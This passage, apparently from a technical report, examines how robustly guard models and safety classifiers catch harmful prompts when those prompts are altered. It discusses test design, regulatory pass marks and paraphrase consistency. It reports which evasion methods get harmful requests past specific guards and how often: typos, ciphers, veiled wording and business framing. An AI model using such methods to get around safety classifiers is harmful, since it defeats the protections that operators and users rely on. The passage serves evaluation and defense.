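| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public and new sets. It scores 26 points lower on the new set only because that set lacks harmless prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught roughly half of the harmful prompts in each set, and Young recommends it for places where new attacks are likely. But the 3.3 8B version did about as well on the new harmful prompts and far better on the public ones, even though its score drops 38 points between the sets. Ranking guards by the size of the drop favours those that did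 poorly on the public prompts.

Qwen3Guard caught about nine in ten of the public harmful prompts but only about a third of the new ones. The new prompts are not rewordings of the public ones, however. Many public prompts ask for something openly harmful or follow known jailbreak patterns, while many of the new ones place the request in a business or research setting. This difference would make the new prompts harder even for a guard that had seen neither set. On the prompts with a business setting, the ten guards had a combined error rate of 97 percent, and the best one caught only a quarter.

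Some of the labels are also questionable. Young prints one new prompt that only asks which security measures protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access). Under many policies, the correct label would be "harmless". The annotators' close agreement shows only that they read the policy the same way.

The 57-point gap therefore combines possible exposure to the public prompts in training with a change in difficulty, and Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points. A cleaner experiment would reword the public prompts, have people check that each version is still equally harmful, and compare a new guard with one released before the prompts were public. If both guards' scores fell by the same amount, the rewordings would simply be harder. A larger drop for the newer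 guard would suggest exposure.

A classifier can score higher on a test set when its training data includes other texts by the same writers. In the second round of their project, Vidgen and colleagues first tested the classifier on new texts by annotators whose other work was in its training data, and it did well. When they held out all the work of some annotators, performance dropped substantially. The classifier had apparently learned those writers' habits as well as what hateful text looks like. A test set from one small team can therefore overstate how well any classifier trained on that team's earlier data would do on other people's writing.

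The same guard can get different scores on the same prompts. Young reran the test with seven formats for the instructions that accompany each prompt. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 percent. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B answered the prompt as a chatbot would, instead of giving a verdict, in about 11 percent of cases. How the evaluator scores such replies affects the result, so two published accuracies may differ for reasons unrelated to the texts.

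### Fixed texts and texts that adapt

In an adaptive test, the tester revises the texts in response to the classifier's predictions, as a persistent user might, whereas the texts in a static test set such as AdvGLUE are fixed. The annotators in *Learning from the Worst* wrote texts for an adaptive test of one classifier, and their finished dataset is a static test set for every other classifier.

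Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoHarmBench* that seven leading language models acting as moderators missed about twice as many harmful texts on average after repeated revision as before. The success rate against one moderator varied about sixfold depending on which model did the rewriting.

As with BODEGA's searches, a score from adaptive testing depends on both the classifier and the tester, so two scores are comparable only if the tester and the number of attempts were the same.

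A static test set avoids this problem, but developers can train on it once it is public. If a set gets easier over time, a fixed pass mark of 70 percent becomes less demanding.

Bowman and Dahl see room for both a conventional fixed benchmark, which developers would use often to check their models, and an occasional competition to see how hard it is to collect valid texts that fool each of several systems. If testers need 3 attempts on average to fool classifier A and 30 to fool classifier B, B is harder to fool, but neither number measures how often the classifier is right about ordinary posts. Similarly, Vidgen and colleagues found that their annotators tricked the classifier less often as the rounds went on, even though they had more practice and better guidance by then.

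## Can a pass mark such as 70 percent be justified?

A pass mark helps most when a developer chooses it before seeing any results. A team that has worked for months on a guard model and promised it to a customer will easily find reasons to accept 64 percent. If the team wrote down 70 percent at the start, it at least has to explain why it lowered the mark. A shared mark also gives buyers and regulators a minimum to demand.

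All of this would be just as true of 60 or 90 percent. Justifying a particular pass mark requires showing that a classifier just above it is good enough for some purpose and that one just below it isn't.

### What published standards require

In 2024 the engineering association IEEE published a standard for this kind of test, the *Standard for Robustness Evaluation Test Methods for a Natural Language Processing Service*. It sorts perturbations into categories, specifies test cases and defines metrics. IEEE's public description of the standard covers accidental errors, such as a repeated word, and deliberate attacks, but mentions no pass mark. Agreed test methods can make two scores comparable without establishing how high a score should be.

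China sets numerical pass marks for chatbots and other generative AI services in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. An appendix on assessment methods calls for at least 1,000 test questions, drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, and also for at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and at most 5 percent of the second.

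These marks apply to the chatbot, not to the classifier that screens it. The appendix expects classifiers to cover all 31 risks and lets assessors use them to check the chatbot's answers, but it sets no minimum accuracy for them. A classifier that misses unacceptable answers makes the chatbot look safer than it is. If 85 percent of the answers are acceptable and the classifier misses 40 percent of the unacceptable ones, it will rate 91 percent as acceptable, assuming no false alarms. People must also check at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90 percent of those must be acceptable too, so this chatbot would almost certainly still fail.

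The document gives no reason for choosing 90 percent instead of 85 or 95. It calls for updating the question banks at least once a month. This makes the questions harder to train on, but a score of 90 percent in March then comes from a slightly different test than the same score in April.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can order a platform to use accredited technology to detect terrorism content or child sexual abuse. Its consultation paper *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024) raised the possibility of independent performance tests for accreditation, for which Ofcom proposed to calculate benchmark values of accuracy, F1 and other metrics. Ofcom later rejected mandatory independent testing and backed an audit, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

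The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) set minimum scores of 80, 60 and 40 percent for the developer's evidence, not for the product's accuracy. An assessor grades the evidence on each question, giving 5 points if it is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations and 0 for anything less. The score is the points earned as a percentage of the maximum. A product needs 80 percent for the evidence on its performance metrics, 40 percent for each other objective and 60 percent for each of four groups of objectives, one of which is robustness. It also needs 60 percent overall, but any product that reaches 60 percent in all four groups meets this requirement automatically, because the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores.

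Ofcom's illustrative list has five questions on performance metrics, so a developer would need full marks on at least four. Developers must report the false alarm rate and explain how they used their results to decide that the product was suitable. The audit therefore allows for different uses needing different error rates. But two accredited products could have very different error rates, and two assessors could disagree about what counts as comprehensive. The government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September 2026.

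Neither the Chinese standard nor the British draft uses the 70 percent figure or sets a minimum accuracy on altered text. Readers can reasonably treat 70 percent as an illustrative round number, like the 80 percent line that Young drew on a chart of guard models to mark strong performance.

An accuracy of 70 percent on altered text can mean very different things, whereas 50 kilometres per hour is the same speed on every road. Using a round number isn't a problem in itself. Speed limits are round too, and a limit of 48 would probably work as well as 50.

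### One classifier on seven tests

Llama Guard 3 8B was the most downloaded guard model when Bassani and Sanchez tested it on 100 harmful prompts. The table shows how many of those prompts it caught under seven conditions in that study. In the "worst of" rows, a prompt counts as caught only if the guard flagged every version.

| Test | Harmful prompts caught | Passes at 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | Yes |
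| Mixed typos | 92% | Yes |
| Worst of five typo settings | 80% | Yes |
| Vowels removed | 78% | Yes |
| Worst of six disguises | 68% | No |
| Veiled expressions | 68% | No |
| Worst of three ciphers | 0% | No |

An evaluator could get this guard to pass by testing it on typos or to fail by testing it on veiled expressions, and in either case could truthfully claim to have tested its robustness to altered text.

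Even if an evaluator uses every test, whether a classifier passes can depend on how the evaluator combines the scores. The study has 15 single alterations: five kinds of typo, six disguises, three ciphers and the veiled expressions. If each alteration counts equally, Llama Guard 3 8B averages 74.8 percent and passes. If each of the four families counts equally, it averages 67.0 percent and fails. The second method raises the ciphers' share of the score from a fifth to a quarter, and the veiled expressions' share from a fifteenth to a quarter. If the evaluator leaves out the ciphers, the averages rise to 89 and 83 percent.

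A developer who commits to 70 percent in advance but leaves these choices until afterwards has therefore committed to very little.

Some evaluators measure how much a score falls instead of how high it is. Bassani and Sanchez call a loss of up to 1 percentage point negligible, a loss of less than 10 points moderate and anything larger severe. A draft standard from ISO, the international standards body, also lists performance drops as one way to assess robustness. This approach usefully accounts for the difficulty of the original prompts.

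A limit on the drop in performance can hide large differences between classifiers. Mixed typos raised the miss rate by 7 points for both Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 2B, a moderate loss in each case. Llama Guard still caught 92 percent of the harmful prompts, while ShieldGemma, which missed 26 percent even without typos, caught 67 percent. A limit on the drop therefore needs a minimum score as well. The cut-offs of 1 and 10 points are also round numbers, which Bassani and Sanchez describe as deliberately strict because guard models matter so much for safety.

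### How many of the texts are harmful

The percentages in the table cover only harmful prompts, but accuracy on a set that includes harmless prompts also depends on the proportion of each. Llama Guard 3 8B labelled all 100 harmful and all 100 harmless prompts in Morse code "harmless", so its accuracy was 0 percent on the harmful prompts and 50 percent overall. On a set with 30 harmful and 70 harmless prompts, it would score 70 percent and pass while missing every harmful prompt.

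The opposite mix rewards the opposite mistake. Young's test set has 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones, so a program that labels everything harmful scores

935 / (935 + 510) = 64.7%

If Young had used 400 harmless prompts instead of 510, a program that blocks every prompt would have scored 70 percent. The ten guards in that study scored between 38.0 and 85.3 percent, and several, including Llama Guard 3 8B, did worse than this program. Those guards were still more useful, because the program would block every harmless prompt.

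A test set with the same mix of content that the classifier will meet in use would favour a program that flags nothing, because most real traffic is harmless. The National Crime Agency asked for explicit ratios of illegal to benign content in British test sets. Ofcom replied that its advice doesn't require a fixed ratio, and that detection tools mostly operate where nearly everything is benign.

Setting a separate mark for each kind of error removes the dependence on the mix of harmful and harmless text. The Chinese standard does this for refusals. A chatbot that refuses everything meets the 95 percent minimum for questions it should refuse but fails the 5 percent maximum for questions it should answer. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be a maximum miss rate and a maximum false alarm rate, both measured on altered text.

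### One try or ten

Suppose a classifier meets a 70 percent pass mark on altered insults, so it misses 30 percent of them. Someone who misspells an insult by accident and posts it once has a 30 percent chance of getting it past the filter. Someone who keeps rewording it has a much better chance. If every try is independent, the chance that at least one of k tries gets through is

1 − 0.7^k

which is 51 percent for two tries, 83 percent for five and 97 percent for ten.

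Real tries aren't independent, because some insults are hard to recognise in any wording and others are easy. The typo results for Llama Guard 3 8B show how much this matters. Its miss rates were 11, 6, 13, 9 and 8 percent for the five typo settings. If the misses had been independent, the guard would have missed at least one version of

1 − (0.89 × 0.94 × 0.87 × 0.91 × 0.92) = 39%

of the prompts. The measured figure was 20 percent. If the same prompts had caused the misses every time, it would have been 13 percent, the highest of the five rates. The six disguises show the same pattern less strongly. Independent misses would have given 44 percent, and the guard actually missed at least one version of 32 percent of the prompts.

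A standard statistical model, the beta-binomial, allows for this by giving each seed text its own miss rate. Its correlation parameter measures how much versions of the same seed succeed or fail together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they all get the same result. A correlation of 0.5 reproduces the 20 percent for the typo settings almost exactly. With that correlation and an average miss rate of 30 percent, at least one of ten tries would succeed 62 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent if the tries were independent.

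That is still twice the miss rate for one try. To keep the chance that any of ten tries gets through to 30 percent, a classifier would have to catch about 88 percent of single tries in this model, or 96.5 percent if the tries were independent. Both figures assume that people reword at random. Someone who learns from each rejection would probably do better, and the correlation between tries may be different for whole-sentence rewordings than for typos.

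An operator can also limit the number of tries. The Standardization Administration of China requires services to set and announce rules for users who repeatedly enter harmful content, with penalties such as suspension. If a service suspends an account after its third flagged message, a user gets at least one harmful message through unless the classifier flags the first three tries. In the model with correlation 0.5, the user succeeds 46 percent of the time. The same classifier therefore offers more protection on a service with suspensions than on one where users can quickly open new accounts.

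### How precisely a test can measure 70 percent

A test set is a sample of the texts a classifier might meet, so its score has a margin of error. With 100 unrelated texts and a true accuracy of 70 percent, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.09

or 9 percentage points either way. A classifier whose true accuracy is 65 percent would pass such a test about one time in six, and one whose true accuracy is 75 percent would fail about one time in ten. If a developer tested five versions of the weaker classifier, each on a fresh set of 100 texts, at least one would pass about 60 percent of the time.

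The margin of error shrinks slowly as the test set grows. Young gives a margin of 2.6 points for 1,445 prompts, at an accuracy of about 50 percent. An evaluator needs about 900 unrelated texts to measure an accuracy near 70 percent to within 3 points, and about 8,000 to measure it to within 1 point.

Many test sets look larger than they are because they contain several versions of each seed text. If "You are a complete clown" is easy for a classifier, "You are a complte clown" probably is too, so the second text adds little information. With k versions of each of n seeds and correlation ρ between versions, the set is worth only

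n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

unrelated texts. For 100 seeds with ten versions each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. The margin of error is then 6.7 points, whereas an evaluator who treated the 1,000 texts as unrelated would report 2.8. Making a hundred versions of each seed would only reduce it to about 6.4 points. Collecting more seeds helps much more, but it costs more, because people have to find and label them while a program can produce the versions.

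A pass mark should therefore come with a rule about uncertainty, such as requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above the mark. Under that rule, a classifier tested on 100 unrelated texts would need to label at least 79 correctly to pass at 70 percent. The rule would rarely pass a classifier whose true accuracy is below 70 percent, but it would fail many whose true accuracy is 75 percent. Developers could reduce these failures by testing on more texts.

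### Deriving a target from costs

A number is easier to defend if it follows from what errors cost. Suppose a film forum receives 100,000 posts a day and 1,000 of them are insults. Hiding a harmless post by mistake costs one unit, for the writer's annoyance and a moderator's time. An insult that stays up costs ten. Readers report half of the missed insults before they do any damage. The daily cost is

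missed insults × (1 − r) × C₁ + false alarms × C₂

where r is the share of misses that another safeguard stops in time, here 0.5, C₁ is the cost of an insult that stays up and C₂ is the cost of a false alarm. Each miss therefore costs five units on average.

Without a classifier, all 1,000 insults get through and the daily cost is 5,000. A classifier that correctly labels 70 percent of the insults and 70 percent of the harmless posts misses 300 insults, at a cost of 1,500, and hides 29,700 harmless posts, at a cost of 29,700. The total is 31,200, about six times the cost of having no classifier. Only 1 in 43 of the posts it hides is an insult. This classifier would pass a balanced test set with a pass mark of 70 percent, even though it would do more harm than good on this forum.

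Now suppose the operator wants to reduce the daily error total to 1,000 units, counting each hidden harmless post as 1 unit and each missed insult as 5. It is considering a better classifier, which hides 500 harmless posts a day. That leaves 500 units, enough for 100 missed insults. Of the day's 1,000 insults, 800 are in plain spelling, and the classifier misses 5 percent of those, or 40. It can therefore miss 60 of the 200 altered insults, or 30 percent, so the pass mark for altered insults is 70 percent.

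These figures were easy to choose so that the answer came out at 70. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Accuracy needed on altered insults |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| People alter 400 of the 1,000 insults, not 200 | 82.5% |
| Readers report none of the missed insults in time | 95% |
| The forum gets 2,000 insults a day, 400 of them altered | 95% |
| An insult that stays up costs 5 units, not 10 | 20% |
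| All traffic doubles but the budget stays at 1,000 | No accuracy is high enough |

In the last row, false alarms on harmless posts use up the budget, so the operator would first have to reduce them or raise the budget. A target of 95 percent may also be out of reach, even for a perfect classifier, if more than 5 percent of the altered insults are no longer insults.

An operator can measure some of these inputs fairly well, such as traffic and the number of false alarms. The number of altered insults is harder to estimate because the ones the classifier misses don't appear in its logs. People would have to read a random sample of the posts it let through, and if 1 in 1,000 is a missed insult, they would read about 1,000 posts to find one. How bad each kind of error is is a matter of judgement, and a forum's owner may disagree about it with the people who receive the insults. But if the target's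 assumptions are written down, they can debate specific ones, and the operator can recalculate the target when the forum changes.

A guard model is often backed by a second safeguard, the chatbot itself, which may refuse a harmful request that the guard has missed. Bassani and Sanchez point out that evading a guard doesn't necessarily produce an unsafe answer. Suppose the guard misses 30 percent of altered requests and the chatbot on its own would answer 10 percent of them. If the two fail independently, 3 percent of the requests get an unsafe answer. If every request that the chatbot would answer also gets past the guard, the figure is 10 percent. An operator who assumes independence could set the guard's target too low, and only testing the two together would show this.

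Average harm is also a poor measure for rare but very serious harms. A thousand missed insults on a film forum are roughly a thousand times as bad as one, so a daily total makes sense there. When a single unsafe answer could do great damage, the operator should base the target on the calculation for repeated tries, which gives the chance that a persistent user ever succeeds.

### When a fixed pass mark makes sense

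The best use for a fixed pass mark is a regression test, which checks whether a new version of a program has lost anything the old one could do. The developer keeps one set of altered texts, both harmful and harmless, with human-checked labels, and runs every new version on it under the same policy. The pass mark can be the old version's score minus an allowance for chance. The developer then has to show only that the service was acceptable before and that the new version shouldn't be worse, not that the score is good enough in general.

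Regression tests can also detect smaller changes than the margins above suggest, because both versions label the same texts. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 unrelated texts right and the new one gets 880. As two separate measurements, these scores are too close to tell apart with confidence. But the developer can look only at the texts on which exactly one version is right. Let b be the number that only the old version gets right and c the number that only the new one gets right. McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guards, calculates

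(b − c)² / (b + c)

and treats a result above 3.84 as unlikely to be chance. If b is 30 and c is 10, the result is 10, so the new version is almost certainly worse on texts like these. If b is 110 and c is 90, the result is 2, and the same drop of 20 texts could easily be chance. In the second case the two versions disagree on 200 texts, so the developer should probably look at those texts before releasing anything, even though the test found no clear drop.

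A pass mark can also serve as a minimum in a contract between a buyer and a developer, if the contract describes the test fully. It should name the texts or the procedure that makes them, the policy, the decision threshold, the number of seeds, how to combine different alterations, and the separate limits on misses and false alarms. For example, a buyer could require a classifier to catch at least 90 percent of 1,000 misspelled insults from the buyer's forum and flag at most 1 percent of harmless posts with the same misspellings. The buyer can justify those numbers from its traffic and costs, and another buyer can reasonably choose different ones.

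A buyer usually learns more when a guard fails such a test than when it passes. ShieldGemma 2B caught only 67 percent of blatant requests with one typo in each keyword, so a buyer who needs to block such requests has good reason to reject it. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 92 percent of them, but a buyer couldn't tell from that score that it would catch 68 percent of veiled requests.

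## Does giving paraphrases the same label show that a classifier is robust?

Paraphrase consistency appeals to operators because they can measure it on recent posts without paying people to label them. Two texts with the same meaning should get the same label, so when the labels differ, operators know that one is wrong without having to work out which. Matching labels are harder to interpret because both may be wrong.

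### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the label flip rate, the share of original texts that have at least one paraphrase with a different label. If a classifier labels "You are a complete clown" harmful but labels one of its five paraphrases harmless, that text counts as one flip. It would also count as one flip if the classifier labeled all five paraphrases harmless.

Score variance uses the classifier's scores instead of its labels. For n versions of a text with scores p₁ to pₙ and an average score of p̄, it is

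variance = ((p₁ − p̄)² + … + (pₙ − p̄)²) / n

Label flips and score variance can disagree as measures of robustness. With a decision threshold of 0.5, two paraphrases that score 0.49 and 0.51 get different labels despite almost equal scores, while two that score 0.55 and 0.95 get the same label. The second pair would get different labels if the operator raised the threshold to 0.6.

Neither measure takes account of whether the labels are right. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, proposed one that does. It is the chance that two randomly chosen paraphrases of the same problem are both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a seed's versions that the classifier labels correctly, then

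P_C = average of (θ² + (1 − θ)²) = 1 − 2 × average of θ(1 − θ)

where the average runs over all seeds. Classifiers A and B, from the invented example with the wet sock insult, each labelled 11 of 15 versions correctly. A made most of its errors on one seed and has a P_C of 91 percent. B spread its errors over four seeds and has a P_C of 64 percent. At their shared accuracy of 73 percent, P_C can't fall below

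1 − 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 61%

so B is nearly as inconsistent as its accuracy allows. (With only three versions per seed, these figures are flattering, because two random draws often land on the same version.)

The same quantities show how much of the variation in correctness comes from wording and how much from some seeds being harder than others. Wording's share is the average of θ(1 − θ), divided by accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which gives 23 percent for A and 91 percent for B. A's developer should therefore look for kinds of insult that A doesn't recognise, while B's developer should work on making B less sensitive to wording.

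Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems, each with two possible answers, and checked them all by hand. On one of the tasks, the language model RoBERTa got 82 percent of the paraphrases right with a P_C of 86 percent, so wording accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in correctness. On the same task, a much simpler model that uses only words and short phrases had a P_C of 100 percent but an accuracy of 52 percent, probably because it chose the same answer every time.

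RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human-written ones in three of the four datasets. The human paraphrases changed more of the words and sentence structure. A flip rate measured on machine-written paraphrases may therefore understate how often a person's rewording would change the label.

Sometimes a model returns no usable label. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) found that rewording the instructions left most models' labels stable but stopped some models from returning labels in the required format.

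### How flips change accuracy

Suppose each seed has one paraphrase with the same correct label. The classifier can label a paraphrase correctly after getting the original right or after getting it wrong. Counting both cases gives

accuracy on paraphrases = accuracy on originals − right answers that flip + wrong answers that flip

with every term a share of all seeds. When there are only two labels, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so the last two terms add up to the flip rate. These four invented classifiers all score 70 percent on the paraphrases.

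| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Right answers that flip | Wrong answers that flip | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| X | 100% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Y | 80% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Z | 70% | 30% | 30% | 60% |

W labels each paraphrase the same as its original, so rewording causes none of its errors. X labels every original correctly but mislabels nearly a third of them after rewording. W and X get the same result under a 70 percent pass mark. Measuring the drop in accuracy would reveal a large problem in X but none in Z, although Z changes its label on most of the texts.

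If each seed has several paraphrases, the equation holds for the average over all pairs of an original and a paraphrase. It doesn't hold for the label flip rate, which counts a seed if any of its paraphrases flips, so it rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase has an independent 5 percent chance of flipping, the label flip rate is 23 percent with five paraphrases per seed and 64 percent with twenty. In practice the rate rises more slowly because flips cluster on certain seeds, but label flip rates measured with different numbers of paraphrases still aren't comparable.

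### Six guard models and their paraphrases

The most detailed study of label flips in guard models is by Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research. They tested a small and a large version of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. The guards scored chatbot replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech detection dataset, and then paraphrases of those replies, which a small language model had written and checked.

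They grouped the replies into bands by the guard's safety score for the original wording, where 0 means certainly harmful and 1 means certainly harmless. The table shows the label flip rate in each band.

| Guard model | Confidently harmful (0–0.25) | Uncertain (0.25–0.75) | Confidently harmless (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
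| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the middle band are unsurprising, since a small change can move a score across the 0.5 threshold. The first column is more worrying, because a guard labelled at least one paraphrase harmless for 36 to 75 percent of the replies it had confidently labelled harmful.

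However, the percentages in that column were probably calculated from very few replies. They look like fractions with small denominators, since 35.71 percent is 5 out of 14 and 53.12 percent is 17 out of 32. If Granite Guardian 2B's figure does come from 14 replies, its 95 percent confidence interval is about 16 to 61 percent. The last column must be based on far more replies, because a rate of 0.06 percent requires at least about 1,500.

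Pinneri and Louizos calculated the study's headline figure, an average flip rate of 36 percent, by giving the three bands equal weight, so a band of a few dozen replies counts as much as one of 1,500. The share of all replies that flipped was probably only a few percent.

Some of the flips may also be correct. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 and the milder "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. But it also gave 0.88 to a pirate-talk version with the same meaning as the original.

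The best evidence of real fragility comes from a set of refusals that people wrote and checked. Refusing a request is harmless whatever the request was. Across many prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average score of 0.98. Yet for at least one prompt, its scores for that sentence and a more formal refusal differed by 0.99, almost the whole scale.

### Training guards to agree with themselves

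Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score paraphrases alike, without using any human labels. For each set of n paraphrases, they chose one target score p̂ and adjusted the guard to reduce the average distance from it:

loss = (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n

The loss is zero when every paraphrase gets the target score, whether or not that score is right. The result therefore depends on how the target is chosen, and they compared three ways of choosing it: the mean, the median and a "skew-aware" rule of their own. The rule has three steps:

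1. Convert each score p to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1.
2. Find the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ of the converted scores and calculate the skewness, (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁). A positive result means a longer tail of high scores.
3. Set the target at about the 25th percentile if the tail is high, the 75th if it is low and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetrical.

Suppose five paraphrases of an insult score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.95. The mean is 0.55, so using it as the target would train the guard to label all five harmless. The skewness is 0.75, which indicates a tail of high scores, so the skew-aware target is 0.35, which trains the guard to label all five harmful.

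The rule works less well when the guard is mostly wrong. If the guard misses four wordings of an insult and catches only the fifth, the fifth's low score is the outlier, and the rule sets a high target. Training then removes the one correct label. Without human labels, the method can't distinguish this case from a harmless reply with one false alarm.

The next table shows the results with the skew-aware target. The flip rates are the equally weighted averages, though four of the six figures after training don't match the published rates for their bands. They differ by 3 to 4 points for the larger Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, and by less than half a point for the two ShieldGemmas. The accuracy figures are for BeaverTails, a separate set of human-labelled replies.

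| Guard model | Average flip rate, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

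Every guard's average flip rate fell, and accuracy rose for five of the six. The gain in accuracy is encouraging because the loss does not reward correct labels.

The improvement in consistency looks smaller when the replies are split into just two groups at the decision threshold. The flip rate fell for all six models among replies that the guard had labelled harmful, but it rose for five of the six among replies labelled harmless, which were the great majority before training. ShieldGemma 2B's flip rate on replies labelled harmless rose from 0.8 to 3.6 percent.

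Llama Guard 3 1B's flip rate for replies labelled harmful fell from 79.49 to 36.78 percent after training. The smallest counts that fit those figures are 31 out of 39 and 32 out of 87. If these are the real counts, the number of flips barely changed, and the rate fell only because the guard labelled more replies harmful.

The average flip rate over score bands can fall without any label changing. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment, divides every log(p / (1 − p)) by a constant T. With T = 5, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.64 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.36. All scores move towards 0.5, but none crosses it. This adjustment alone cut ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate from 29.8 to 1.1 percent, because it moved many stable replies into the middle band. Pinneri and Louizos point out that the labels stay the same, and they also publish the rates split at 0.5, which don't change.

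To test whether the training generalised, they reworded replies in four styles that the guards hadn't trained on: Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. They conclude that it did, but the results are mixed. Flip rates fell for all six guards on replies the guards had confidently labelled harmful. On those confidently labelled harmless, the rates fell for three guards and rose for the other three, in one case from 19 to 27 percent.

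That guard was Granite Guardian 8B. Before training, it changed its label on 0.06 percent of confidently harmless replies after ordinary paraphrasing and on 19 percent after paraphrasing in these styles. Testing it only on ordinary paraphrases would have made it look almost perfectly consistent.

### Consistent and wrong

Of the three training targets, the mean produced the fewest flips in the middle band. With it, the larger guards flipped on 14 percent of those replies and the smaller ones on 3 percent, compared with 29 and 32 percent with the skew-aware target. But accuracy fell by about 1 percent, and some of the guards no longer gave any reply a confidently harmful score. Pinneri and Louizos explain that averaging pushed the scores towards "harmless". That shift can itself reduce flips, since a guard that labels everything harmless never flips.

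ShieldGemma 2B shows that a guard can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. After training with the skew-aware target, it had the lowest average flip rate of the six guards, 6.5 percent, but its accuracy was 49 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Its F1 score of about 0.61 suggests that it labelled most replies harmless, including most of the harmful ones. Accuracy was 48 percent before the training, so the training neither caused the problem nor fixed it.

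*Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested whether medical imaging models' consistent answers depend on the right information. The researchers asked models yes/no questions about chest X-rays, reworded the questions, and then asked the same questions with the X-ray removed. On one dataset, a model called LLaVA-Rad changed its answer under rewording for only 1.5 percent of the questions. For the other 98.5 percent, its answer was also the same without the X-ray. Its accuracy was still 83 percent, because the correct answer to 81 percent of the questions was "yes".

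Sadanandan and Behzadan report a correlation of −0.89 between a model's flip rate and the share of its answers that are both consistent and independent of the image. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that flips on 80 percent of questions can answer at most 20 percent consistently. A fairer measure is the share of consistent answers that stay the same without the X-ray. When they trained the model MedGemma for consistency, its flip rate on a balanced dataset fell from 43 to 4 percent, and this share rose from 45 to 82 percent.

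Similar training had the opposite effect on LLaVA-Rad. On the balanced dataset, its flip rate fell from 31 to 22 percent, and the share of its consistent answers that stayed the same without the X-ray fell from 94 to 72 percent. So training for consistency can make a model ignore the X-ray, but it doesn't always. For any single question, an answer that stays the same without the X-ray is also weak evidence that the model ignored it, because the model may have used the X-ray and reached the answer it would have guessed.

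### No flips in 300 tries

Suppose an evaluator samples n paraphrases at random and none of them flips. If the true chance of a flip is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent gives the largest flip rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

q ≈ 3 / n

With 300 paraphrases and no flips, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the flip rate is below about 1 percent.

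The calculation assumes 300 independent paraphrases, but a language model that rewords text often repeats itself. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), a model reworded each of 200 questions twice. For 138 of them, it produced the same rewording both times, so the 400 paraphrases included at most 262 different ones. An evaluator should remove duplicates before using the formula.

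The bound also applies only to paraphrases drawn at random from the same source. Suppose a sentence has a million acceptable wordings and the classifier gets 100 of them wrong. A random sample of 300 would miss all 100 about 97 percent of the time. A search, or a person who keeps rewording a rejected post, is much more likely to find one of them.

A classifier's accuracy can depend heavily on which words are altered. In Jin and colleagues' test on short film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 68 percent when randomly chosen words were altered and 12 percent when the highest-ranked words were.

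### Labels that should change

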